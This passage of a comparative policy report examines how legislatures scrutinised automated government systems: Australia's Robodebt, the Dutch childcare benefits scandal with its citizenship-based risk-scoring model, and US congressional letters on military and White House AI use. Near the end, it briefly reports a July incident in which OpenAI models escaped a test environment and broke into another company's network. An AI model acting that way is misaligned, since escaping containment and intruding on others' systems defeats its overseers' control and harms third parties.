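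The deception of the Ombudsman matters most for the Senate. In early 2017 he asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department sent a new opinion, which an in-house lawyer had written after the investigation began, and did not include the 2014 advice. The new opinion allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, the department sent the 2014 advice and explained the contradiction. It told him that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax data, so a new law was no longer necessary. But the plan had always given recipients that opportunity. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson knew these statements were misleading.

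He then published the conclusion that ministers used to rebut the Senate committee. Wilson and another Social Services official, Catherine Halbert, also appeared before that committee in 2017, as the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Public hearings* records. The anti-corruption investigation did not examine what they told senators, because it covered only the cabinet proposal, the dealings with the Ombudsman, a consultants' report and the 2018 legal advice. It cleared Halbert, and its findings do not suggest that either woman misled the committee.

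Outside bodies could not easily have tested that evidence, because the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 bars courts and royal commissions from questioning the truth of what a witness told parliament. The rule protects witnesses and members from lawsuits, but it leaves the Senate to detect false answers, and in this case the Senate lacked the documents it needed to do so.

Compulsory questioning can establish the facts, but it can also make it harder to punish the people questioned. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell's or Wilson's case to prosecutors, because key admissions they made in its hearings are not admissible in a criminal trial.

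### Cabinet secrecy after the Royal Commission

The refusal to release the Executive Minute was based on cabinet confidentiality. Section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts cabinet documents, including drafts and briefings, whatever they contain. O'Donovan notes that Services Australia withheld the minute long after the scheme had become a national scandal, on the ground that nobody had officially disclosed cabinet's role in approving it. The secrecy let ministers keep presenting averaging as a side effect of people failing to reply, when the minute showed it was the foundation of the plan.

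Holmes recommended repealing section 34 and changing the Cabinet Handbook, the government's rules for ministers, so that a document could be kept secret only for an identifiable public interest reason, and no longer just because it was classed as a cabinet document. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists both changes among its 57 recommendations.

Defenders of cabinet secrecy argue that officials give franker advice when they know it will stay private. Holmes answered that nothing she had seen in the briefs or cabinet papers suggested a habit of frankness that disclosure could damage. O'Donovan calls Robodebt a control experiment, because officials kept the warning out of the cabinet proposal even though they knew cabinet rules and legal privilege would protect what they wrote. Secrecy did not make these officials frank, which weakens the usual justification for a blanket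 exemption, though one scheme cannot show that openness would never make officials more guarded.

The government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations in its response of 13 November 2023, according to Services Australia. That count excluded the repeal of section 34. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, had told parliament in July that there were 57 recommendations, but the government later treated the repeal as a "closing observation" and kept the exemption, as the left-wing newspaper Green Left reported in *Labor falls short on Robodebt royal commission measures*. Holmes did put the repeal under that heading and gave it no number, but she plainly meant it as a recommendation.

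In October 2025 the independent MP Helen Haines asked why a new freedom-of-information bill would expand cabinet secrecy when the commission had recommended the opposite. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, replied that the question's premise was incorrect, according to The Point (2025).

Under further reforms, proposals to cabinet should now state whether they need a change in the law, and departments should attach any legal advice on the question. A separate bill, described in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, implemented recommendations to create a duty to assist the Ombudsman and strengthen his powers to obtain information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had made the changes to budget procedure and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. These measures should help warnings reach ministers and the Ombudsman,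 but they give senators no new right to see those warnings.

### How often governments obey the Senate

The Senate's order for the Robodebt legal advice was one of many orders for documents that governments have refused. *Still Shrouded in Secrecy* (2025), by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research institute, found that governments complied with 92% of these orders in the 1993–96 Parliament and about 33% in the 2022–25 Parliament. The Labor government that set up the Robodebt royal commission was in office during the later period. The Greens' *Greens demand greater transparency after Albanese Government ranked among worst* (2025) puts that period's rate at 32.8%, the second-lowest since 1993.

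For the two most recent Parliaments, the institute used the Senate's list of orders and counted those marked "complied with" or "substantially complied with" as successes. It counted partial compliance as failure and left out orders for which no documents existed. It took most earlier figures from *Odgers' Australian Senate Practice*, the standard procedural manual, and reconstructed the 2016–19 figure by comparing the orders with a minister's letter about those the government had not obeyed.

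Small differences between Parliaments may therefore reflect how records were kept. The figure also changes while a Parliament is sitting. For example, an earlier edition from the Centre for Public Integrity put the same government's rate at 20%. These problems alone cannot explain a fall from 92% to 33%, but the fall doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. The institute acknowledges that its data do not separate immunity claims the Senate accepted from those it contested, and that every claim might be valid.

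Immunity claims have also increased. The Morrison government made 47 in the 1,014 days of the 2019–22 Parliament, about one every three weeks, and the Albanese government made 142 in 1,040 days, about one a week. Part of the increase may come from senators making more orders. The percentages also give every order equal weight, so an order for the Robodebt advice, which concerned hundreds of thousands of people, would count the same as an order for routine letters.

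The institute wants the Senate to have an independent legal arbiter like the one in New South Wales. In 2020, an arbiter could have read the 2014 advice in private and told senators whether releasing it would really damage the Commonwealth's defence, without showing it to the claimants. But an arbiter can do this only if the government hands over the documents. Victoria's upper house has rules for an arbiter but has never been able to use them, because no Victorian government has handed over the papers in dispute.

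### Automated penalties for jobseekers

Australia still uses automation to stop people's benefits. The employment department runs a compliance system for jobseekers, who can lose payments if they do not meet conditions such as applying for work. A 2025 review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the system applied penalties and suspended payments automatically "without sufficient safeguards". The quotation comes from *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* (apcentre), by an anti-poverty group that wants the penalties abolished. The group says the review confirms that the system does not operate lawfully, and objects that Deloitte still saw no grounds for stopping it.

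The legal problem is similar to Robodebt's because in both cases the law requires more than the software checks. Robodebt used averaging to make up income figures, whereas the compliance system reacts to a record that someone has missed a requirement. Holmes recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions and a consistent legal framework for them, under which agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Published rules would let senators compare the compliance system with the statute without asking the department for anything.

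Legislators would still have to ask whether lawyers had warned the department before it automated the penalties, and when. A question limited to the dates of any advice and whether it recommended changing the law would be harder to refuse than an order for the full text. The order proposed in November 2021 would have required the Executive Minute and revised answers to questions about the Robodebt advice. If ministers had given only the dates, senators would have learned that the first warning came before the scheme began.

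## The Netherlands: the childcare benefits scandal, from questions to sworn inquiry

Australian senators had to wait for a new government to appoint a royal commission on Robodebt, but the Dutch House of Representatives (the Tweede Kamer, the lower house) can hold a sworn inquiry itself. It has done so twice over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of small mistakes. The government resigned over the first committee's report, but that committee did not examine the algorithm that had helped to choose which parents to check. The second committee examined it but could not get enough of the files to work out how it had operated.

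### The recovery rule and the risk-scoring model

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs. The benefits department of the tax authority pays this allowance in advance, and parents add a personal contribution. Parents on the lowest incomes get the most.

The greatest damage came from a rule that parents had to repay a whole year's allowance if the department found a mistake in their file, such as a missing signature or a partly paid contribution. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the first committee's report, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. Under it, a parent who received €15,000 in a year and paid all but €500 of the personal contribution would have to repay the full €15,000. In 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, which in this example is €500, but the department continued to demand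 the full allowance.

Most people who owed the department money could get a repayment plan based on their income, with no further instalments after two years. The department refused such plans to anyone it considered guilty of "malice or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €625 a month in the example. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. It applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later sample check found the label unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases, for instance because nobody had properly recorded a reason.

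No statute explicitly required that parents receive either the full allowance or nothing. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. He replied that it could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits, though he called the strict reading "arguable". The department chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld that choice until 23 October 2019.

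The risk-scoring model was used earlier, when the department decided whose applications to check. From 2013 it scored applications on several dozen indicators, after being trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand and could ask for more documents. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign parents with a valid residence permit have the same right to the allowance, so citizenship did not help establish who was entitled to it. Another indicator was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long an immigrant has lived in the country.

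Parents with high scores had to provide more proof and could wait longer for their money. If a check found a small mistake, the recovery rule turned it into a debt. The model made foreign parents more likely to face a check, and the rule determined how much they owed if they failed it. The rule had also done harm before the model existed. In 2012, parents who used the childcare organisation De Appelbloesem were already facing full repayment.

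In 2013 the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to pursue childcare agencies that organised fraud. When officials suspected an agency, the department could stop the allowances of all its clients before examining any of them individually. It did this in CAF 11, the case that made the scandal public, which concerned an agency in Eindhoven, although investigators had found no evidence of fraud there. CAF used the model's scores to add detail to tips it had received, but not to pick its cases. Many accounts of the scandal treat the team and the model as one, or blame the model for what the team did.

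Nationality causes similar confusion. The model's nationality indicator distinguished only between Dutch citizens and everyone else. The department kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities separately, in the database used to pay allowances, and had no legal ground for keeping them there.

### What MPs asked and what ministers answered

On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the tax authority had to pay a CAF 11 parent whose allowance it had stopped in 2014. On 10 July Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP, put written questions about the ruling to Eric Wiebes, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance. Before Wiebes replied, the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families in the same case, which he began after hearing from their lawyer, Eva González Pérez. He found that the department had left the families in an impossible position for a long time and caused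 them serious financial problems. On 14 September Wiebes told Omtzigt that he had seen no sign of unnecessary harm to parents. Testifying under oath in 2020, Wiebes called that answer "idiotic".

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser, had written to her managers that the department had made errors in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents, but nobody told the minister, Wiebes.

Renske Leijten, a Socialist Party MP, came closest to finding the model, which had been running for almost five years when she sent 15 questions to the new state secretary, Menno Snel, on 29 March 2018. She sent them after a television report that the tax authority had withheld documents in court. In question 11, she asked whether the tax authority used algorithms that could leave people completely stuck because of a wrong risk assessment, and she cited a newspaper article on algorithms that push Americans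 into poverty (Tweede Kamer, 2018). Her question was better than the British one about "automated decision making" because it covered a system that only advises officials.

According to a Tweede Kamer notice (2018), the ministry could not answer Leijten's questions within the normal three weeks. Snel answered them on 16 May, after 48 days (Leijten and Snel, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2018). In October 2021, Leijten was still asking the government to publish the risk-selection system.

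On the same day in May, Snel answered questions from the finance committee. According to the record printed by the Tweede Kamer, the Christian Democrats had described a trap in which the department stopped parents' allowance without explanation, then years later let them prove that they had kept paying the full cost of childcare, exactly on time, without it. Many could not afford that and had stopped working. The committee also asked what parents could do if the department had wrongly accused them of malice or gross negligence, but Snel did not answer all of these questions.

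MPs also had trouble getting documents. According to the second inquiry's report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), Snel let them read eight internal documents on CAF 11 in confidence in August and September 2018. Omtzigt asked for everything that could be made public. Snel sent a letter with information from the documents and explained that, under standing cabinet policy, internal documents were not a subject for political debate.

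This policy became known as the Rutte doctrine, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte. It drew on the Dutch freedom-of-information act, which protected officials' "personal policy views". MPs have a stronger right to information under the constitution than citizens had under that act, because a minister may refuse an MP's request only in the interest of the state. Withholding frank advice may sometimes meet that test. But the 2020 committee found that ministries regularly interpreted "personal policy views" too broadly, and a legal adviser's finding that her department had made errors is hard to describe as a personal view.

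### Journalists, parents and the regulator

On 28 May 2019 two journalists, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, emailed the finance ministry to ask whether there had been any fraud at the agency in the CAF 11 case and when the tax authority had received signs of it. Officials drew up a timeline to answer them and discovered that the tax authority had wrongly claimed that the municipal health service had warned it about the agency in 2013, and that the ministry had misinformed the House. Omtzigt had been asking about the same case for almost two years. Snel learned on 4 June how weak the case against the parents had been. In a debate on 4 July he apologised to them and conceded that many more parents might be affected.

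The "malice or gross negligence" label stayed obscure for longer. In 2019 the Socialist Party set up a hotline for parents, and in August the party gave Snel a collection of their cases, several of which mentioned the label. After press coverage and another request from the finance committee in October, officials explained to Snel how they used it. They reported that the tax authority had rejected about two-thirds of applications for personal repayment plans on this ground, often from the people with the lowest incomes and the largest debts.

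Freedom-of-information requests were no faster at this stage. The two journalists had made a large one in July 2019, and the ministry decided to miss the legal deadline and risk a penalty so that it could release the documents together with an advisory committee's report and the government's response to it. Rutte accepted this plan and later called it sensible. Snel resigned on 18 December 2019.

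The House learned from the Dutch data protection authority, which had its own power to inspect the systems, how the model had used citizenship. In July 2020 the regulator reported that the department's use of citizenship as an indicator, at least from March 2016 to October 2018, was unlawful and discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about CAF's searches by nationality. It also found that the payment database still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens in January 2020. Only 3,400 of them had applied for childcare allowance, so most of this data did not concern the parents in the scandal. In 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

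In *Xenophobic Machines*, published on 26 October 2021, Amnesty International argued that scoring people by citizenship was a form of racial profiling, and that staff who reviewed an application saw its high score but not the reasons for it. The next day Leijten asked the government to publish the selection system before the end of that week's budget debate. The state secretary told the House that a substantive reply within a day was impossible, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 26 November.

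On 8 December 2021 the government told the House that it had not used the model in connection with CAF investigations in the benefits department. It corrected this in April 2022. Staff who assessed fraud tips had been adding the model's scores to their assessments, and could share them with the people working on CAF cases. By the time of the correction, the House had held one sworn investigation and begun another, and ministers were still correcting basic facts about the model.

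### The 2020 committee

On 2 June 2020 the House voted for a parliamentary interrogation, a shorter form of sworn inquiry with narrower powers to obtain documents. The committee had eight members, including Leijten, from eight parties and groups. It had to establish what ministers and the most senior officials had known about the hard line on childcare allowance, what they had done about it and why it had lasted so long, and to report before Christmas.

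On 14 July the inquiry committee demanded documents from eight ministries. To save time, it limited the demand to two subjects, a ministerial committee on fraud and the follow-up to the Ombudsman's report. It also asked only for papers that had reached a deputy director-general or someone more senior. This second limit suited an inquiry into what people at the top had known, but it would exclude any warning from junior staff that their managers had suppressed.

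The committee set a deadline of 1 September, then extended it to 1 October for documents that were not ready. The finance ministry sent six folders on 1 September, 14 on 15 September and ten on 1 October. Another small batch came on 10 November, six days before the hearings. The ministry blamed the delay on the size and timing of the demand. The committee found this hard to accept, since MPs had been asking for the same information for some time and several investigators had already examined it. The ministry had also blacked out passages it called irrelevant but the committee thought were within the inquiry's scope.

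The social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, at first sent papers with hardly any comments from ministers or senior officials, although the committee had explicitly asked for them. Without comments, a memo does not show whether the minister read it or what he decided. The committee had to repeat its request, and it had the same problem with Rutte's ministry, which eventually sent some documents with underlined passages, along with notes saying that it had found no comments. Rutte testified that his ministry was very small and that "almost everything is done verbally". If so, a demand for documents could never have revealed much about the prime minister's part in the affair.

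A week before the committee published its report, officials informally gave it documents that did contain comments, handwritten by the state secretary for finance. The ministry had earlier sent the committee versions without them. The annotated versions surfaced because of a citizen's freedom-of-information request, after parliament's constitutional power of inquiry had failed to produce them. The committee wrote that it could not assume it had received everything it had asked for.

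Palmen's memorandum shows the risk of requesting papers only from senior officials. It came to light because of a request from the House, and the committee then obtained it through a supplementary demand. The government had at first withheld its most important parts from MPs, and sent the House the full text only after the committee had called Palmen as a witness and had her advice read out at a public hearing. The public setting mattered more here than the oath, because ministers had nothing left to protect once the advice had been read out.

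More came out after the hearings, which ran from 16 to 26 November. On 27 November the government sent the House a February 2016 memo with a proposal to label every parent who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Nobody had yet established whether the department adopted the proposal. Two weeks before the report, the government also extended its compensation scheme to people who had received other benefits, although witnesses had testified that there were no signs of errors with those benefits.

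The committee reported on 17 December that the parents had "never had a chance", and it blamed the government, parliament and the courts. Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The report covers the recovery rule and the label at length but mentions the risk-scoring model only briefly. The House had left blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality out of the committee's remit, and the data protection authority had already investigated the use of nationality. As a result, no minister had to explain under oath in 2020 who had approved the model or what advice they had received about it.

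Prosecutors looked into possible perjury at the hearings. Perjury requires proof that a witness knew the testimony was false. Wiebes, for example, had testified that he could not remember anyone telling him about the dilemma of stopping the allowances of whole groups that included innocent parents. Such an answer is very hard to disprove without a record of the conversation.

### The full inquiry of 2022–24

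The House set up a second committee on 3 February 2022 to find out how the scandal had been possible, this time with the full powers of a parliamentary inquiry, so even ministers had to attend if it called them. According to the official English summary of the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the committee held 40 hearings between 6 September and 5 October 2023. Five of its eight members lost their seats in an early election that November, and the remaining three completed the report and presented it on 26 February 2024.

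This committee could examine the model, and it found that the department had introduced it hastily. In April 2013 the department's managers agreed to develop it as a pilot with the consultancy Deloitte. Five days later a television programme reported that a Bulgarian gang was obtaining Dutch benefits with false addresses. Senior officials decided to speed up the work, and staff developed, tested and launched the model over the long weekend of 27–30 April. They chose indicators from their own experience and did not test them statistically. Nobody wrote a functional design or assessed the effect on data protection. Paul Veringmeier, the official who led the team, testified that such assessments were not customary at the time and that the department already used the same data for checks after payment.

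Deloitte had designed the model to find applications with mistakes, but the department also used its scores to look for fraud. In a 2016 presentation, Deloitte warned that the department was not retraining the model regularly and did not understand risk scores well enough. Meanwhile, staff were relying on the scores for more and more purposes, including joint inspections with other public bodies.

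The committee could not go much further, because the finance ministry did not supply the model, its input data or the results of its runs. The ministry sent scorecards, some general software and two sets of training data, from 2014 and 2019, but the committee could not tell from these how the training cases had affected the scores. Because compulsory powers can only produce records that somebody has kept, a duty to preserve each version of a risk-scoring model, with its inputs and results, would help a legislature examine it years later more than a stronger subpoena would.

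The best evidence about who was affected is a table that officials compiled in December 2019 for the advisory committee on the scandal. It reached the House almost two years later. The inquiry report attributes its data to an older check, which picked out every claim above €20,000 a year and sent it to the same manual reviews as claims the model selected.

| Characteristic | Highest-ranked group | Everyone else |
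|---|---|---|
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single parent | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The income gap follows largely from the design, since the poorest parents receive the largest allowances. This may also explain part of the nationality gap, if foreign parents were more often poor or single. The government made a similar argument in 2021, but added that it could not rule out bias in the model. The table does not show whether this argument is right, because it does not compare Dutch and foreign parents with the same income and hours. It also gives no error rates.

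The committee found the same weaknesses in other systems that selected people for checks. One was SyRI, which linked government databases to find possible benefit fraud. It gave up to 20 points to people who paid tax on three or more dogs, on the theory that they might have undeclared income. A coalition of civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because outsiders could not check how the system worked and it did not protect privacy enough. The committee concluded that, across these systems, agencies had ignored legal safeguards and used unproven indicators, so certain groups came under suspicion more often. The agencies then made this worse by sharing the scores with one another.

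It recommended a larger budget for the data protection authority and a change to equal treatment law. That law did not cover acts that only the government can perform, such as paying a benefit or checking for fraud. People who suspected a risk profile had discriminated against them therefore had no independent body to judge their complaint.

### Parliament's own part in the scandal

The 2024 report concludes that most MPs failed both as lawmakers and in scrutinising the government, and that some MPs and journalists had pushed for the harsh policy. In November 2013, after the Bulgarian fraud, the House unanimously passed a law that tightened the rules on benefits. Omtzigt had warned that innocent partners would have to wait for money, and proposed amendments to protect them. The House accepted none of them, but his party still voted for the law. One MP from the far-right Freedom Party said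 he no longer wanted to get in the state secretary's way.

MPs also knew about the recovery rule long before 2017, because they kept hearing about individual cases. In January 2016 two of them asked about parents at De Parel, a childcare organisation whose owner had committed fraud and left them with the bill. Wiebes replied that the law required the tax authority to reclaim everything, and that the Council of State had confirmed this. He did not mention that the government's own lawyer had considered a milder reading possible in 2009. That spring the House rejected a Socialist Party motion to collect only the unpaid contributions from the De Parel parents. Better information might have changed some votes, but MPs already knew how the rule affected these families.

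The record up to 2017 supports Bouwmeester's view that weak scrutiny by parliament and the courts let the scandal last so long. Scrutiny had more effect afterwards, even before any committee had heard a witness. In the summer of 2019, Snel had allowed compulsory debt collection to continue in cases like CAF 11. On 4 November, Omtzigt, Leijten and a Liberal MP, Helma Lodders, proposed a motion to stop this, and during the debate Snel agreed to suspend compulsory collection in all benefit cases.

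The 2024 committee also wrote that the scandal would never have surfaced without the persistence of MPs and journalists. The committee's members were MPs, and the timeline suggests their colleagues played a smaller role than that. Omtzigt's first questions followed a court ruling, Leijten's followed a television report, and the ministry found its own error when journalists asked about it. MPs contributed mostly by continuing to ask questions, which kept ministers answering until an answer proved false.

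### Officials' advice and the AI register

When it resigned, the cabinet promised to give up the Rutte doctrine. In 2021 ministries began publishing the memos on which ministers base their decisions, alongside letters and bills sent to parliament. The Open Government Act replaced the old freedom-of-information law in May 2022. The new act still protects personal policy views, but facts, forecasts and policy alternatives no longer count as personal views.

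Publishing memos should help MPs see which options a minister rejected and what officials said about the risks. It would not have exposed Palmen's advice, which never reached the minister, or anything that Rutte's staff settled verbally. Officials may also write less down if they know a memo will become public. This is the usual argument for secrecy, and it should be taken seriously because the ministry kept few notes even under the old rules. A duty to record who advised what, and when, would address the problem more directly.

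The government opened a public register of AI and other algorithms in December 2022. Public bodies decide what to enter. If the register had existed in 2018, Leijten could have learned from an entry listing the risk-scoring model's data that the model used citizenship. As with the British register, nobody knows how much is missing from it.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and operations, audited nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it asked 70 organisations what AI they were using or trying out. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. Not every experiment belongs there, so the share that should have been registered but wasn't is probably smaller than 95%. The auditors also found that the organisations had not assessed the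 risks of more than half of the systems they used. Legislators can use a count of systems like this one without having to rely on the register or question each ministry.

### Compensation

In November 2019 the advisory committee proposed a small first compensation scheme. It would pay the CAF 11 parents about 125% of the allowance they had lost for 2012 to 2014, plus €500 for each half-year since the first correction. By 24 December, 280 of the 287 parents had received their money.

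Compensating everyone has been much harder. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the department had wronged, after a quick first check, with a fuller assessment of their losses to follow. Almost 70,000 people had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. A flat payment after a quick check reaches people sooner but risks paying some who lost little or nothing. Checking every file first would have avoided many of those payments, but it would have made the real victims prove their case to the state again. In 2017 Palmen's managers had rejected her advice to compensate the first parents. In December 2024 she became the state secretary in charge of the scheme.

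## The United States: requests about military and White House use of AI

The Dutch House set up two sworn inquiries into the childcare benefits scandal because majorities voted for them. In the United States Congress, the majority party also controls subpoenas, and in 2026 Republicans held both chambers. So Democrats who wanted to know how the military and the White House were using frontier models mostly had to write letters, which the administration could ignore.

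### Who can compel an answer

House of Representatives rules let a committee issue a subpoena by majority vote or give that power to its chair, and most committees give it to the chair. Senate committees make their own rules, and many require the chair to get either a committee vote or the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

Minority members can also propose a subpoena and try to win votes from the majority. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Democrat, moved in a House subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the motion passed with the support of three Republicans. The case was unusual because many Republican voters also wanted to see the files.

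A 1928 statute, section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code, seems to offer the minority something better. Under this "seven-member rule", an executive agency "shall submit any information requested of it" if seven members of the House Oversight Committee ask about a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. Five members of the Senate's homeland security committee have the same right. On paper, this is a much stronger minority power than a British written question because it covers documents as well as answers, but the statute sets no deadline or penalty and does not mention lawsuits.

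Courts have never settled whether members of Congress can enforce the rule. In 2001 Henry Waxman and other House Democrats used it to request adjusted census figures. A federal judge in California ruled for them, but an appeals court vacated the ruling after a freedom-of-information lawsuit won the release of the same figures.

In 2017 Democrats on the Oversight Committee asked the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, about its lease of a Washington building to Donald Trump's hotel business. The GSA refused and the members sued. In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020) a federal appeals court ruled two to one that they could sue, because the refusal had denied them information the statute entitled them to. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, the members dropped their lawsuit, and the Court then vacated the 2020 ruling.

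The Democrats' main letters about AI in 2026 could not have relied on the rule anyway. Only two members signed the House letter, and the five senators who signed the longest Senate letter sit on other committees. The rule also covers only executive agencies, which probably excludes the president and his closest staff.

### Two reported military failures

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that the American military had prepared to intercept a ship after intelligence from AI misidentified it. Within four days three Democratic senators had written to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The three were Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, their party's senior members on the intelligence committee, the armed services committee and the defence spending subcommittee respectively.

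The senators also raised an earlier American strike on Minab, in Iran. They made their claims cautiously in the letter, which the news agency IANS quotes at length in *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They cited "public reports" that a targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab. On the ship, they wrote of "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a falsehood that a model presents as fact, in intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed. IANS noted that nothing the senators released independently established either failure.

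A strike on an Iranian elementary school, apparently the one at Minab, killed 123 children, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). The reports about the ship and the school describe different kinds of error. If a model invented the ship's identity, the model was partly at fault. Old map data can mislead any targeting system, with or without AI, so an investigator at Minab would first need to find out who was responsible for updating the data and whether anyone checked the target before the strike.

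The senators asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, unrestricted access to investigate both incidents. They wanted the investigations to start immediately and more of the findings to be made public. They also asked the inspectors to establish whether AI-enabled targeting had had other significant, undisclosed failures. This last request was the most useful because it went beyond what reporters had already found. It is unclear whether Hegseth or Clayton replied.

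Asking an inspector general was sensible. *Inspectors General Live!*, by the law professor Goldsmith (2026), describes a report on the Iran war that Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general and a Trump appointee, published with two colleagues in September. Hegseth had denied that the war was causing a munitions shortage, but Moring reported "strategic inventory shortfalls" and put the cost of the war up to 29 June at $33.4 billion.

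According to Goldsmith, this came out because Congress had required it. By law, a lead inspector general must report every quarter on any overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days. But *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the council that appoints the lead inspector general did so only in June, more than three months into the war and after a senator had asked about it. That senator's questions had more effect than most because they concerned a duty the council already had. Moring could presumably cover AI targeting in a later quarterly report without waiting for Hegseth to answer the three senators.

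However, inspectors general depend on the people they investigate. Hegseth can legally stop the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though he would have to report this to Congress. Trump has fired more than 20 inspectors general. An earlier investigation went ahead without full cooperation. In 2025 Steven Stebbins, then the acting inspector general, agreed to examine Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal for military matters. Good Morning America reported that the request came from Reed and Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the armed services committee.

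Hegseth refused an interview and would not hand over his phone, according to press reports that LaFond collected for Talking Points Memo, but he submitted written answers. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats call for Hegseth to resign* reported that Stebbins still found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy and put troops at risk. Warner, Reed and Coons were asking for a similar investigation, but no Republican chair had signed their request.

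### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of what the public knows about the limits on military AI comes from Anthropic, whose talks with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026. Anthropic's contract had barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 4 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, calling this necessary to protect national security. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) pointed out that the law reserves that label for adversaries who might sabotage a system.

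Anthropic's lawsuits put the disagreement on the public record and made the government defend its reasons in court. When Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the designation on 23 March, she drew on Anthropic's lawsuit and a newspaper's account of the failed talks. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in its summary of the ruling that a California court had found a parallel designation in August to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

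On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other suppliers to run their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, complaining that despite earlier requests from Congress he had given no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of the contracts by 20 July and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any supplier narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. She also asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of choosing targets and, if so, how it checked the results.

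This was a better request than one for "AI policy" would have been, because a reader can check whether a contract contains a limit. The Pentagon's announcement had measured success by the amount of use, reporting that in five months more than 1.3 million employees had used the tools, written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Those figures don't measure how often the tools were wrong.

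The German government's worry that hostile services could tamper with an agency's data also applies to targeting models. But an enemy gains little from reading a clause on surveillance of Americans, and Warren allowed for classified answers by asking for unclassified ones only "to the maximum extent practicable".

Suppliers are another source of such details. OpenAI published an account of its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, long before the senators had any text from the government. In March Warner's office sent questions to suppliers, including whether their contracts required a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises an autonomous attack and can intervene. Companies can ignore a senator's letter as easily as the Pentagon can. They usually publish only what makes them look good, and a supplier on good terms with its customer has no reason to sue.

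### The unpublished AI framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after private negotiations.

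Five Democratic senators responded to these events with a letter, which the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) published on 3 August. The senators also cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. They sent six officials nine questions and asked for answers within 30 days. They wanted to know how the government decided that a model was dangerous, what legal authority it had to restrict one, which officials made the decision and how a company could appeal.

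On the day the senators wrote, a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

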